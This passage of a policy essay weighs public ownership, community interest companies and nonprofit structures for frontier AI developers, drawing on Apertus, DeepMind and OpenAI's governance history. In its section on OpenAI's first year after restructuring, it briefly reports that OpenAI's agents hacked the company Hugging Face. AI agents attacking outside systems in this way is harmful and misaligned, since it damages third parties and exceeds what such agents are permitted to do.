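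Apertus is well behind the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* also reports that the original 70-billion-parameter model trails others of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, reasons better and can handle images and sound, but Artificialy says it is still weaker than other downloadable models at multi-step tasks. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

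By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, and its community manager knew of at least 70 organisations or projects running it. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with it, and a Singaporean programme has adapted it for South-East Asian languages. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not yet judged it good enough for clients.

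Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is not meant to compete with private frontier models (CSCS, 2026), so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not matching them. But Apertus also can't show that a state could run a frontier developer, which would need vastly more computing power and several hundred more specialists.

The language model BLOOM, an earlier public effort, had similar limits. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries helped to build it, and the company Hugging Face coordinated the work and trained the model on a French public supercomputer at a subsidised rate, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Both projects relied on researchers who already had university posts or other jobs, and on machines that governments had bought for science in general.

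### Pay and recruitment

Lockwood, who worked on US government supercomputers before joining the AI industry, calls a public attempt to match the largest AI companies "not tractable, full stop". He thinks staffing is the biggest obstacle to the public developer that Sitaraman and Pascal propose. They hope to hire affordable employees who believe in the mission, but he says no such people exist in frontier AI and the government would have to pay some employees more than the president earns. He also expects ambitious researchers to dislike working by consensus and with colleagues who are hard to fire.

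The best reply starts with an example he himself praises, the US Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories, which are publicly owned but avoid civil service pay. The government can also pay very high salaries directly. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, paid its chief executive about $10 million in 2023, roughly 25 times the president's salary.

Apertus is evidence against a different part of the criticism. Its builders could train a large model in the open and publish their methods, which few private developers now allow. That freedom attracts some excellent researchers, especially early in their careers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) add in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that free models are of little use to people without the computers to run them or the staff to adapt and oversee them. A public body could provide both without having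 to beat Anthropic at hiring.

Lockwood's argument is therefore persuasive for a public frontier developer that pays ordinary government salaries, but much less so for more modest public AI. It is partly persuasive for a frontier laboratory run by a contractor. The laboratory's managers could offer market salaries, but not shares that might make an engineer rich, and politicians would have to defend paying hundreds of people more than they earn themselves.

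### Slow purchases and yearly budgets

Public buyers have to treat bidders fairly, and that takes time. In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It awarded the replacement in December 2022. An AI developer that waited more than four years for computers would miss several generations of models.

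Not every public purchase is so slow. Sitaraman and Pascal expect in-house work to be faster than contracting, though Lockwood disagrees, and governments can shorten their purchasing procedures in an emergency. Switzerland bought the chips for Alps before the United States restricted their export. That was as much luck as planning, because Switzerland could not have known about the restrictions. A country that has to order chips later may not get them.

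Budgets are a harder problem for the United States because Congress approves much government spending one year at a time and sometimes fails to. Lockwood points out that a private company would never leave a data centre full of chips idle for weeks because of a political argument. The federal shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. If a public developer with Anthropic's computing costs had stopped work for that long, it would have wasted about $2 billion.

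A US agency also generally can't promise money that Congress has not yet approved, so it could not make long-term commitments like Anthropic's $900 billion for computing and infrastructure. Congress could solve this by approving several years' funding at once, or money that stays available until the agency spends it. The TVA avoids the problem by funding itself from electricity sales and borrowing. An AI developer could do the same only if it earned enough from customers, and OpenAI's quarterly losses still exceed its revenue.

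### Interference and changes of government

Hart and colleagues describe how politicians can use a public company to reward supporters with jobs or unusually high wages, which is a reason to privatise. But politicians who take bribes may prefer private ownership. A company will pay a bribe to buy a prison because it can profit from it for a long time, while a public manager whom the government can replace tomorrow has much less reason to pay one. Whether public AI is a good idea therefore depends on whether patronage or bribery is more common in the country.

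Political favours at a public AI developer would more likely be data centres in politically important districts than jobs for researchers. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that officials would also have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He expects markets to find better ones by letting many companies try. This is a strong argument against a single national developer, but Switzerland built a public model without preventing others from building their own.

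The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises that some governments meddle in these companies for political reasons, while others are so distant that nobody holds the managers to account. It recommends that governments set broad goals, choose a qualified board and then let the board run the company.

Elections can undo such arrangements. France's government privatised 22 companies between 1986 and 1988, the Socialists who replaced it stopped the sales, and another government resumed them in 1993. The TVA's directors serve staggered five-year terms, which are supposed to protect them from changes of government. In 2020, President Trump dismissed the chairman and attacked the chief executive's pay. In 2025 he dismissed more directors, and for months the board had too few members to take major decisions. A frontier developer in that position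 might be unable to approve a new data centre or decide whether to release a model.

A private board can be paralysed too, as OpenAI's nearly was in 2023. Voters may also want a new government to change the developer's direction. Long terms for directors reduce disruption but make the developer less responsive to elections, so a state has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Secrecy and accountability

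Supporters of public ownership promise that elected representatives will hold the developer to account. That is difficult if the work is secret, as it would be in the classified facility that Sitaraman and Pascal have in mind. IELP Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) says that a few government experts making technical decisions behind closed doors is "not necessarily the democratic ideal". Its author would prefer detailed regulation of private companies, but doubts that American legislators can write it yet.

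Apertus avoids the problem of secrecy by publishing everything, which is reasonable for a model of its ability but would be reckless for one that could help build a biological weapon. For more dangerous systems, a state would need a compromise, such as letting a committee of legislators and outside inspectors with security clearance see the work, and publishing the budget, the safety rules and any serious accidents. Companies keep secrets too, and Lockwood believes the leading ones guard their models at least as closely as the government would. But the government can still investigate a secretive company, whereas if it owned the developer, it would be investigating itself.

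### Owner, customer and regulator

The US government already regulates AI developers and buys from them. In June 2026 it made Anthropic disable its newest models worldwide over security concerns, then let the company restore them, according to The State of AI, a commentary site. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials had discussed taking shares in AI companies by then, but the government did not own any.

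Zhang (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, warns in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that a government with shares in a developer may hesitate to act against it on safety, competition or content. Zhang also fears that the developer could become "too big to fail", so that taxpayers would have to rescue it.

The larger the government's stake in an AI company, the more it could lose by ordering a model withdrawn. If such an order cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent from its price on 4 December, a public fund with half the shares would lose about $85 billion, and one with 5 per cent would lose about $8.5 billion. The government already has a smaller interest of this kind, because it taxes companies' profits and investors' gains. A stake would also leave ministers with a visible loss to explain, and the public would not see the accident that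 their order prevented.

A state that owns and regulates a model has a greater conflict of interest if it is also a customer. An army that depends on the model will want it kept running, even if the regulator has found a fault. If the same minister is responsible for owning, regulating and using the model, nobody has the job of arguing that it should be stopped.

Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share Zhang's concern about public shareholdings. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, they argue that these shareholdings make companies more likely to influence the government. Their proposal to nationalise failed developers is consistent with that argument, because a national laboratory has no private shareholders to protect. But its managers would still want to release their model, and a ministry would still want the project to succeed.

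Zhang still defends state investment through China's national AI fund, which began with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), because it invests across the industry, from chips to applications, and can encourage companies to work together. DeepSeek, for example, has adapted its models to Huawei's chips. But it had started doing so before the fund invested, and the fund bought only about 0.3 per cent of the company, so it is hard to credit the fund's stake for this cooperation. Critics also point to corruption and waste in China's earlier semiconductor funds.

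The usual remedy for the conflict, which the OECD recommends, is to give the roles of owner and regulator to different bodies. Singapore created Temasek in 1974 to take over company shares from the finance ministry, so that the ministry could concentrate on policy. France set up a state shareholding agency in 2004. These bodies can formally separate the owner's interests from the regulator's, but they depend on people who are willing to disagree with each other. That may be harder when the people are close, as in Singapore, where Temasek's chief executive was married to the prime minister for 17 years.

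Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety regulation, also regulates the reactors of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In 1985 the TVA shut down all its working reactors because of safety problems, and the regulator kept them closed until it was satisfied with the repairs. The first restarted in 1988.

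So one public body can restrain another, even when doing so is very expensive. An AI regulator would need its own engineers, its own budget and the legal power to stop a release without asking the ministry that owned the developer. It would also need protection from the president, who appoints the heads of both the Tennessee Valley Authority and the nuclear regulator. Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in June 2025.

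## What a community interest company could not do for a powerful AI system

A community interest company (CIC) would avoid the conflict of interest between owner and regulator, because no ministry would own it. But Parliament did not create the form with frontier AI in mind. Parliament could remove some of the form's limits by amending the statute, though not those that come from the cost of frontier AI or from how easily people can copy model weights.

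### Dividends on £65 billion

Suppose a CIC raises £65 billion from private investors, about the size of Anthropic's share offering, and eventually has £10 billion in distributable profits. The most it can pay those investors is

0.35 × £10 billion = £3.5 billion

which is a return of about 5.4 per cent on their £65 billion. The US government pays about 3.4 per cent on its debt, so investors would get two percentage points more for taking a far greater risk. If the company closed, they would get back at most the £65 billion and any dividend it still owed them, however valuable its models had become.

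Even that dividend could take years to arrive. Under *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*, distributable profits are a company's accumulated profits minus its accumulated losses. A developer that lost £30 billion before its first profitable year would have to earn £30 billion before it could pay a dividend, unless it formally wrote off the losses against its share capital.

Later on, the same definition helps investors. Profits that the company keeps remain in the total, so the 35 per cent cap applies to them again the following year. If the company earns £10 billion every year, pays the largest dividend it can and keeps the rest, the dividends grow:

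| Year | Distributable profits | Largest dividend | Return on £65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10.0bn | £3.5bn | 5.4% |
| 2 | £16.5bn | £5.8bn | 8.9% |
| 3 | £20.7bn | £7.3bn | 11.2% |
| 5 | £25.3bn | £8.8bn | 13.6% |
| Long run | £28.6bn | £10.0bn | 15.4% |

According to the Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, the cap ensures that the other 65 per cent of profits goes back into the company or to the community. But on these figures investors could eventually take as much each year as the company earned, though only if the directors saved the profits. If they spent £6.5 billion a year on free medical models, the dividend would stay at £3.5 billion. If they spent it on data centres, the company might not have the cash for a larger dividend.

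The dividend cap is the easiest of the limits to change. Until 2014, CICs also had a cap on the dividend for each share. ACCA's *Community interest companies* explains that this cap began at 5 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. For shares issued from April 2010, it rose to 20 per cent of the amount paid for the share. Rollits' *Proposed Changes to Community Interest Company Regulation to Encourage Investors* describes how the government then dropped it to attract investors. The Regulator can raise the 35 per cent cap with a minister's approval and three months' notice. A much higher cap would bring in more money but leave less for the community.

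### Share prices and staff pay

Suppose the directors spend £6.5 billion a year on the community, so each £100 share pays £5.40 a year. An investor who wants a 10 per cent return would pay about £54 for that share. The same investor would pay about £154 for a share in an ordinary company that made the same profit and paid all of it out. The CIC's first shareholders would lose almost half their money if they sold, even though the company had succeeded. Most would foresee this and refuse to pay £100.

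A takeover bid would not raise the share price, because the asset lock would still apply to a buyer who bought every share. The model rules in *Alternative Provisions Prescribed for the Memorandum or Articles* also let directors refuse a new shareholder they disapprove of, and give them two months to send notice of the refusal. This power keeps out hostile buyers but makes the shares harder to sell.

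A CIC would also struggle to recruit engineers, who often join AI companies for shares that may multiply in value. A CIC's shares are unlikely to do that. The company could offer large cash bonuses instead, but it would need the money immediately, when it would probably still be making losses. The law also limits directors' pay. According to the guidance, a CIC that pays its directors more than they are worth to it and its community may be breaching the asset lock.

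### Loans, grants and public money

At 8 per cent interest, an ordinary £65 billion loan would cost £5.2 billion a year, and the company would have to pay this even when it made a loss. Lenders would also want security. Data centres would provide some, but a model that a competitor may overtake within months is poor security for a ten-year loan.

Investors who lend to risky start-ups often want the right to exchange their loans for shares, as Amazon can at Anthropic. That right is worth much less if the shares pay capped dividends. A lender could ask for a share of revenue, but the Regulations treat interest as performance-related if it depends on profits, turnover or anything in the balance sheet, so the 20 per cent cap would apply. If the lender had a one-in-five chance of losing everything within a year, the expected repayment on each £1 would be

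0.8 × £1.20 = £0.96

The lender would expect to lose money even at the highest rate the law allows.

Grants could fill the gap only if the donors were extraordinarily rich. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation are that rich. The shares the founders have pledged to give away were worth more than $110 billion at the offer price. A charitable foundation would also be a much better shareholder for a CIC than a pension fund, because dividends paid to it can be exempt from the cap. But nearly all this wealth is in shares of existing AI companies, so the donors would have to sell some of them to fund a competitor, and the shares they kept would lose value if the competitor did well.

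The remaining source is public money. A government could lend or give a CIC £65 billion without owning it, but the company would then depend on whoever approved the next payment. Chime, a CIC that provided National Health Service hearing care in Devon, had this problem on a much smaller scale. According to PwC's *Joint Liquidators’ Progress report* (2026), the local health board changed the terms of Chime's contract, and the directors decided the work was no longer financially viable. They did not bid for the next contract, and the company went into liquidation in April 2025.

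Private shareholders would earn so little from a CIC because of the law. But a CIC without shares can still do useful work if it needs only a few million pounds. A frontier developer needs thousands of times more, so most of the funding problem comes from the amount needed.

### What the asset lock does not protect

After Chime failed, its liquidators sold its intellectual property for £4,750 and data on its ear-wax removal customers for £3,900. The buyer was Scrivens, a commercial hearing-care company, which also took over Chime's premises in Exeter. PwC expects ordinary creditors to receive about 30 pence for each pound they are owed, so nothing will remain for a charity or another CIC. The liquidators did what the law requires, and the liquidators of a failed AI developer would have to sell its weights in the same way.

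HCT Group, a much larger transport charity with an income of £124 million and 2,000 staff, also sold businesses to commercial companies as it collapsed. Civil Society's *£124m London red bus charity closes due to financial difficulties* (2022) reports that Stagecoach bought its London bus operations in August 2022, and Stonham's *HCT put into administration* (2022) reports that Kelsian Group took over its Channel Islands services. The Companies House register entry *HCT Group Operations Community Interest Company* records that one of the group's companies, a CIC, entered administration that September. HCT is weaker evidence about the asset lock than Chime, because the buses may have belonged to a group company other than the CIC, but it does show that a large social enterprise may have to sell its best businesses quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on computing matched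 HCT's annual income about every three days.

A healthy CIC can sell its weights too, but their full market value is hard to check when there are few possible buyers and the weights may be out of date by next year. The model rules count creating a right over property as a transfer, which probably includes licensing the weights. A licence sold to an arms company at full price would need no approval from the Regulator, but a free copy for a hospital probably would, unless the hospital was a charity named in the CIC's articles.

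The asset lock does not cover safety tests, military work or who may use a model. A CIC could release a dangerous model without breaching the lock, and might still pass the undemanding community interest test. It could also choose a very narrow community, because under the Regulations any group may qualify if its members share a readily identifiable characteristic that other people lack. A CIC could therefore give a powerful model only to the residents of one English county while exposing people everywhere else to its risks.

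Founders can partly fill these gaps in the statute by writing stricter articles. They could ban the sale of the weights, exclude weapons work or require outside tests before each release. But members could normally delete any of these rules by a three-quarters vote, because the law makes only the standard asset-lock rules permanent.

A change to the company's stated objects has no effect until the Regulator of Community Interest Companies approves it, according to the Regulator's form *Application to alter the objects of a Community Interest Company*. The company must also have taken reasonable steps to tell the people affected. Those people have no vote, and the Regulator does not have to decide whether the old purpose was better. If the community is all of humanity, it is hard to know what steps would be reasonable.

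Members can also take the company out of CIC law, but it would still have an asset lock. A CIC can become a charity. It can also become a community benefit society, a registered society run for the community, if it accepts a similar lock, according to the FCA's *RFCCBS 3.7 Conversion from a community interest company*.

### The Regulator's capacity

The office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies approved 8,376 applications and handled 23,202 company reports, according to its *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025). If nine staff shared this work equally over 220 working days, each would deal with about 16 documents a day. The office spent just over £10 for each of the 37,081 CICs on the register. It generated £473,670 in fees, almost £100,000 more than it spent, but under the Act such fees go to the Treasury's general account.

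None of the year's 36 complaints concerned the transfer of assets. Seven, the largest group, came from confusion about whether an organisation was a CIC or a charity, and five alleged financial mismanagement. The Official Property Holder, who would look after any weights the Regulator took from a company, has no staff, and spent nothing and received no property that year.

The government set up the Regulator to be "light touch", and under the guidance it isn't expected to actively supervise individual companies, so it relies heavily on annual reports and complaints. This record therefore doesn't show that it neglected the job. Relying on reports and complaints may be reasonable for a repair café, whose customers can see what it does, but outsiders may learn that a frontier model is dangerous only after the company has released it.

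To judge a developer properly, the Regulator would need engineers who could test its models, a great deal of computing power and protection against theft. The *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* partly meets this need by allowing the Regulator to appoint outsiders to investigate a company. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, would be an obvious choice. The Regulator can also order an audit of a company's accounts but has to pay for it, and auditing a large AI developer would probably cost more than the Regulator's office spends in a year.

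Expert help would not give the Regulator more legal power. Suppose the investigators concluded that a new model was dangerous, but the company was well run, its property was safe and reasonable people still disagreed about whether its work was beneficial. The Regulator might have no grounds to remove a director or block a deal. Even if it could remove a director, the members could appoint a replacement with the same views. The Regulator can replace the members only if the company is a political party, a political campaigning organisation or a subsidiary of one.

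Parliament could give the office more money and stronger powers, but it could not make safety tests reliable.

### Subsidiaries, copies and people abroad

A British CIC might run its models through an ordinary subsidiary in the United States. The asset lock would cover the CIC's shares in the subsidiary, but not the subsidiary's own assets. If the CIC transferred its models' weights to the subsidiary for shares of equal value, the subsidiary could sell more shares to investors and pay them uncapped dividends. That would solve much of the funding problem by moving the AI outside the asset lock. The CIC's directors would keep some control while the CIC held most of the subsidiary's votes, but each sale of voting shares to investors would reduce that control.

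Copies of the weights held abroad are harder to control. The Regulator can order someone who holds a CIC's property to hand it over, and a British court can punish a refusal as contempt. That threat means little to a foreign company with no staff or assets in Britain. Even if the Official Property Holder became the legal owner of the weights, a copy on a server in Virginia would still work. The Act allows the Regulator to share information with foreign authorities, but those authorities would decide whether to act.

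The community that a CIC serves can include the whole world, but its members have few rights. If a teacher in Kenya complained that a CIC's model was harming her pupils and the Regulator did nothing, she could not take the case to the Appeal Officer, who hears appeals from companies and others directly subject to the Regulator's decisions. Nor could a British teacher. Either could ask a court to review the Regulator's inaction, but the case would be hard to win because the Act leaves so much to the Regulator's judgement. British voters can at least elect a Parliament that might change the law. The Kenyan teacher has no vote, even though that Parliament could also weaken or abolish the asset lock.

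### Possible repairs

One remedy is to give a public body a special share with a veto over particular decisions, like the US government's golden share in U.S. Steel. The body could block any sale or licence of the weights, any military contract and any change to its own veto. It would need a veto over changes to the articles, or the other members could vote its powers away. The share would also make the public body a member of the company, which matters because non-members are not allowed to appoint most of a CIC's directors. Each director would have one vote, because the model rules forbid giving any director more.

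A special share would close the largest gap in the asset lock while the company was solvent. It probably would not stop a liquidator from selling the weights to pay creditors, and it would raise no money. It would also give a public body power over a company whose main attraction was its independence from politicians. That problem would be smaller if the share were held by a body with its own board and secure funding rather than by a minister.

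The company could also have a charity as its only member. The charity would appoint the board, and the charity's trustees would have a legal duty to pursue its charitable purpose. This would protect the purpose better than leaving control with founders who could rewrite the articles, but how well it worked would depend largely on who chose the trustees. The charity would also need enough money to fund the developer, because the dividend cap would apply again if the company took on private shareholders.

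An international organisation could be the CIC's sole member instead. Governments from many countries would then choose the board, which is the best way to give people outside Britain some influence. The CIC would be an ordinary British company for most legal purposes, so people harmed by its AI could sue it. If the UN owned the system directly, its immunity could block such a claim. The organisation's member governments would still have to fund the CIC, and the British state could still intervene.

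Parliament could go further and pass an act for a new kind of AI company. The act could forbid the sale of weights without consent, require safety tests, pay for a specialist regulator through a levy and let people abroad bring claims. Britain already has special insolvency rules for water companies, which keep the water running while administrators deal with the debts. The act could include similar rules to keep the weights secure if the AI company failed, until a suitable new owner took over.

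An act of Parliament written for the company could remove nearly all the limits that come from CIC law. The Treasury could guarantee the company's loans, which would make them much cheaper. But a government that had guaranteed £65 billion would want a say in how the company spent it, so the arrangement might be little different from state ownership. A later Parliament could repeal the act, and no British statute could recover every copy of the weights from abroad.

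A less ambitious plan would leave AI development to an investor-owned company and give a CIC a special share in it. Investors would supply the capital, while the CIC could veto dangerous releases or appoint some of the directors, much as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. The CIC would need only enough money for a small expert staff. Unlike a private trust, it would have to publish a report every year, and a public official could remove its directors for misconduct. Its founders would have to ban the sale of the special share, because the asset lock alone would not stop the CIC from selling its veto to the highest bidder.

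## Whether a public purpose written into a company survives investors and competitors

Stricter articles or a special share could legally protect a company's public purpose, but keeping to it is harder when the company needs billions of dollars and its competitors don't share that purpose. Two leading AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, have faced this problem. DeepMind's founders sold their company and then tried to remove it from the buyer's control. OpenAI's founders began with a public purpose and brought in investors later.

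### DeepMind and the "global interest company"

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They sold it to Google in 2014 on condition that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Hassabis, excerpted in the magazine Colossus, describes the founders' later attempts to limit Google's control.

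DeepMind's founders first tried a safety board, which met in 2015 and failed almost at once. Elon Musk took part, and by the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI as a competitor.

The founders then proposed a governing board with three seats each for DeepMind, Google's parent Alphabet, and independent members. Neither side could have outvoted the other without at least two of the independents, so control of the board would have depended heavily on who chose them.

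Their most ambitious plan was to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", which would be limited by guarantee, so Alphabet would hold no shares in it. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion to the plan. A 2018 term sheet provided for $15 billion of funding over ten years, but term sheets are usually not binding. No final contract followed, and the talks ended in 2021. Two years later, with ChatGPT threatening its search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

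Google already owned DeepMind's shares and research, which was enough to defeat the plan because nothing could change without its consent. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would still have owned the company.

The legal form also created a funding problem. Hoffman's $1 billion would have had to be a gift or a loan, and at the term sheet's spending rate of $1.5 billion a year, it would have lasted eight months. If Google had supplied the rest, it could have influenced an independent DeepMind by threatening to stop paying. A frontier developer today would need far more than $1.5 billion a year.

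DeepMind never became a guarantee company, so its history is not evidence of whether a public purpose would have survived in one. Mallaby's account may also favour DeepMind's side, because he spent more than thirty hours talking to Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

The condition about military use has not lasted either. Hassabis, who had the most reason to hold Google to its promise, works for Google. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned in 2026, says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose.

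### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that it could benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase *Silicon Sovereigns* quotes from their announcement. Its certificate of incorporation also committed it to open-sourcing its technology "when applicable", a qualifier that gave the directors wide discretion to keep models secret later.

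Donations did not cover OpenAI's cost of training large models, so in March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and give them to staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Chicago Booth's podcast *Capitalisn't* gives the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion, with any further profit going to the nonprofit.

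The cap was so high that it hardly restrained anyone in the short run. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) quotes a journalist who said the cap "might as well not exist". Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, so at the highest multiple its cap would have been $1.3 trillion, more than OpenAI is worth today. But OpenAI's founders thought AGI might earn far more than any existing company, and in that case the cap would have sent most of the money to the public.

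### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, whom the board removed as chairman the same day, resigned as president. By the next day investors and staff were pressing the directors to take both men back, according to Fan and Nguyen. On 20 November Microsoft offered the two men a new laboratory, and nearly all OpenAI employees threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated both and then resigned.

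Altman returned on 22 November under a new board of three. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only director to keep a seat. Inside Philanthropy notes that he is the only member of the old board still serving.

The evidence is mixed on whether profit defeated purpose at OpenAI, as people often say it did. The directors refused to give the company's leaders specific examples of Altman's lack of candour, so employees had little reason to believe that the public interest required his dismissal. The employees' letter accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission. Many of them also held stakes in the company that could have lost most of their value, and their signatures don't show which concern mattered more. Either way, their threat to leave had more effect than the board's legal right to dismiss Altman.

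### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI next planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business altogether. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, persuaded the company to change the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

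This is the best evidence from either case that a written purpose can matter. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, two public officials had legal standing to object when it tried to stop being one. An ordinary start-up that stated the same purpose on its website could have dropped it without anyone's permission.

The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, on conditions that the two attorneys general negotiated. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detail. The main conditions still leave OpenAI a good deal of freedom:

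| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors | Most of the same people can sit on both boards |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' profits | Directors may disagree about which decisions concern safety |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one within OpenAI's own risk limits | The committee has to be willing to use this power |
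| The Foundation must approve changes to the mission, a sale of the company or new shares that carry votes for directors | Its board can give its approval |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of mission or control | The notice gives California time to object but no automatic veto |

The Foundation's power comes from special shares called Class N, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take it to court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

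Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, considers the rule about safety decisions the most important concession. The rule goes further than the law on public benefit corporations. If a delay for extra tests would cost $2 billion, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count that loss as a reason not to delay, but OpenAI's directors must ignore it if the decision is about safety.

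The restructuring also replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had let investors and staff take the first $1 trillion of profits, with the nonprofit getting everything above that. If total profits were X trillion dollars, the nonprofit would have done equally well under both arrangements when

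X − 1 = 0.26X, so X ≈ 1.35

If total profits are $1 trillion, the nonprofit now gets $260 billion, where before it would have got nothing. If they are $10 trillion, it gets $2.6 trillion instead of the $9 trillion it would have got before. The real caps were more complicated, and the nonprofit also received rights to more shares, but the example shows that the public now does better if OpenAI is fairly successful and much worse if AGI makes it as rich as its founders once imagined.

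### The first year under the new conditions

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published in October 2026. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second member who is not on the company's board. Christiano also sits on the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment satisfied the agreement and put an expert in a position to object, but the nine members who sit on both boards can still outvote the other two.

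The same review criticizes OpenAI for removing the word "safety" from its mission statement and breaking up four safety teams in about two years. OpenAI broke up one of these, the Preparedness team, shortly before its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in the summer. California's attorney general is investigating the hack, and that investigation will be a better test of the 2025 conditions than anything OpenAI has published about them.

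In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the hack. They believe the company punished them for speaking up or for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it is still committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, which makes it harder for them to enforce a company's public purpose.

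The day after the restructuring, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who had predicted that the nonprofit's control would be "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim overstates the history, since the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023. It is more persuasive about the present board, because most of its members would have to overrule their own decisions about the business.

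The Foundation has so far given away little. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, EconoTimes reports, or 0.025 per cent of its $167 billion holding at the end of the year. It promised $25 billion for health and AI safety only in late October, so 2026 will be a fairer test. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI's shares, so if its safety committee stopped a release, it could lose billions of dollars that it had meant to spend on medical research.

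### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding purpose and enriching themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding promise to remain purely nonprofit, and that the company had to change because advanced AI costs so much.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, as Musk alleged. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

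The time limit was three years, and the court found that Musk knew, or should have known, about the change of direction long before he sued. Because companies usually abandon a purpose gradually, a donor may lose the right to sue while waiting for enough evidence. Musk also owned a competitor by then, so he was a poor representative of the public. An attorney general is a better one, if the state elects someone who cares about representing the public in such cases.

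### Who pushes a company away from its purpose

Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the model of private prisons, and Luigi Zingales call this gradual change "amoral drift". They were thinking of listed companies. Suppose a buyer offers shareholders a higher price because it plans to make the company more profitable by doing something harmful. Each shareholder cares about the harm, but only in proportion to the chance that one person's decision will settle the outcome. A shareholder therefore sells if

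gain from selling > (chance of deciding the outcome) × (personal cost of feeling responsible)

A shareholder who would gain $10 a share by selling to a buyer planning a harmful change might refuse if avoiding responsibility for that change was worth $30 to them. But if their decision has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, that $30 counts for only 0.3 cents, so they sell. Boards that expect this may make the harmful change themselves to keep buyers away.

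OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their public purpose by limiting shareholders' power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that they guarded against the wrong people, because staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits can push a company towards profit without a shareholder vote. It calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". At OpenAI, the superstakeholders were its employees, whom it could not replace, and Microsoft, which provided money and computers.

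This fits the events of 2023 better than those of 2025. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, the terms allowed it to invest billions less if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. This ordinary investor pressure worked even though the nonprofit controlled every board seat. Investors can influence a company without votes if it will soon need more of their money, and OpenAI will need a lot. It has $1.15 trillion of long-term infrastructure commitments, according to Tom's Hardware, and Brockman thinks it will be ready to go public in 2027.

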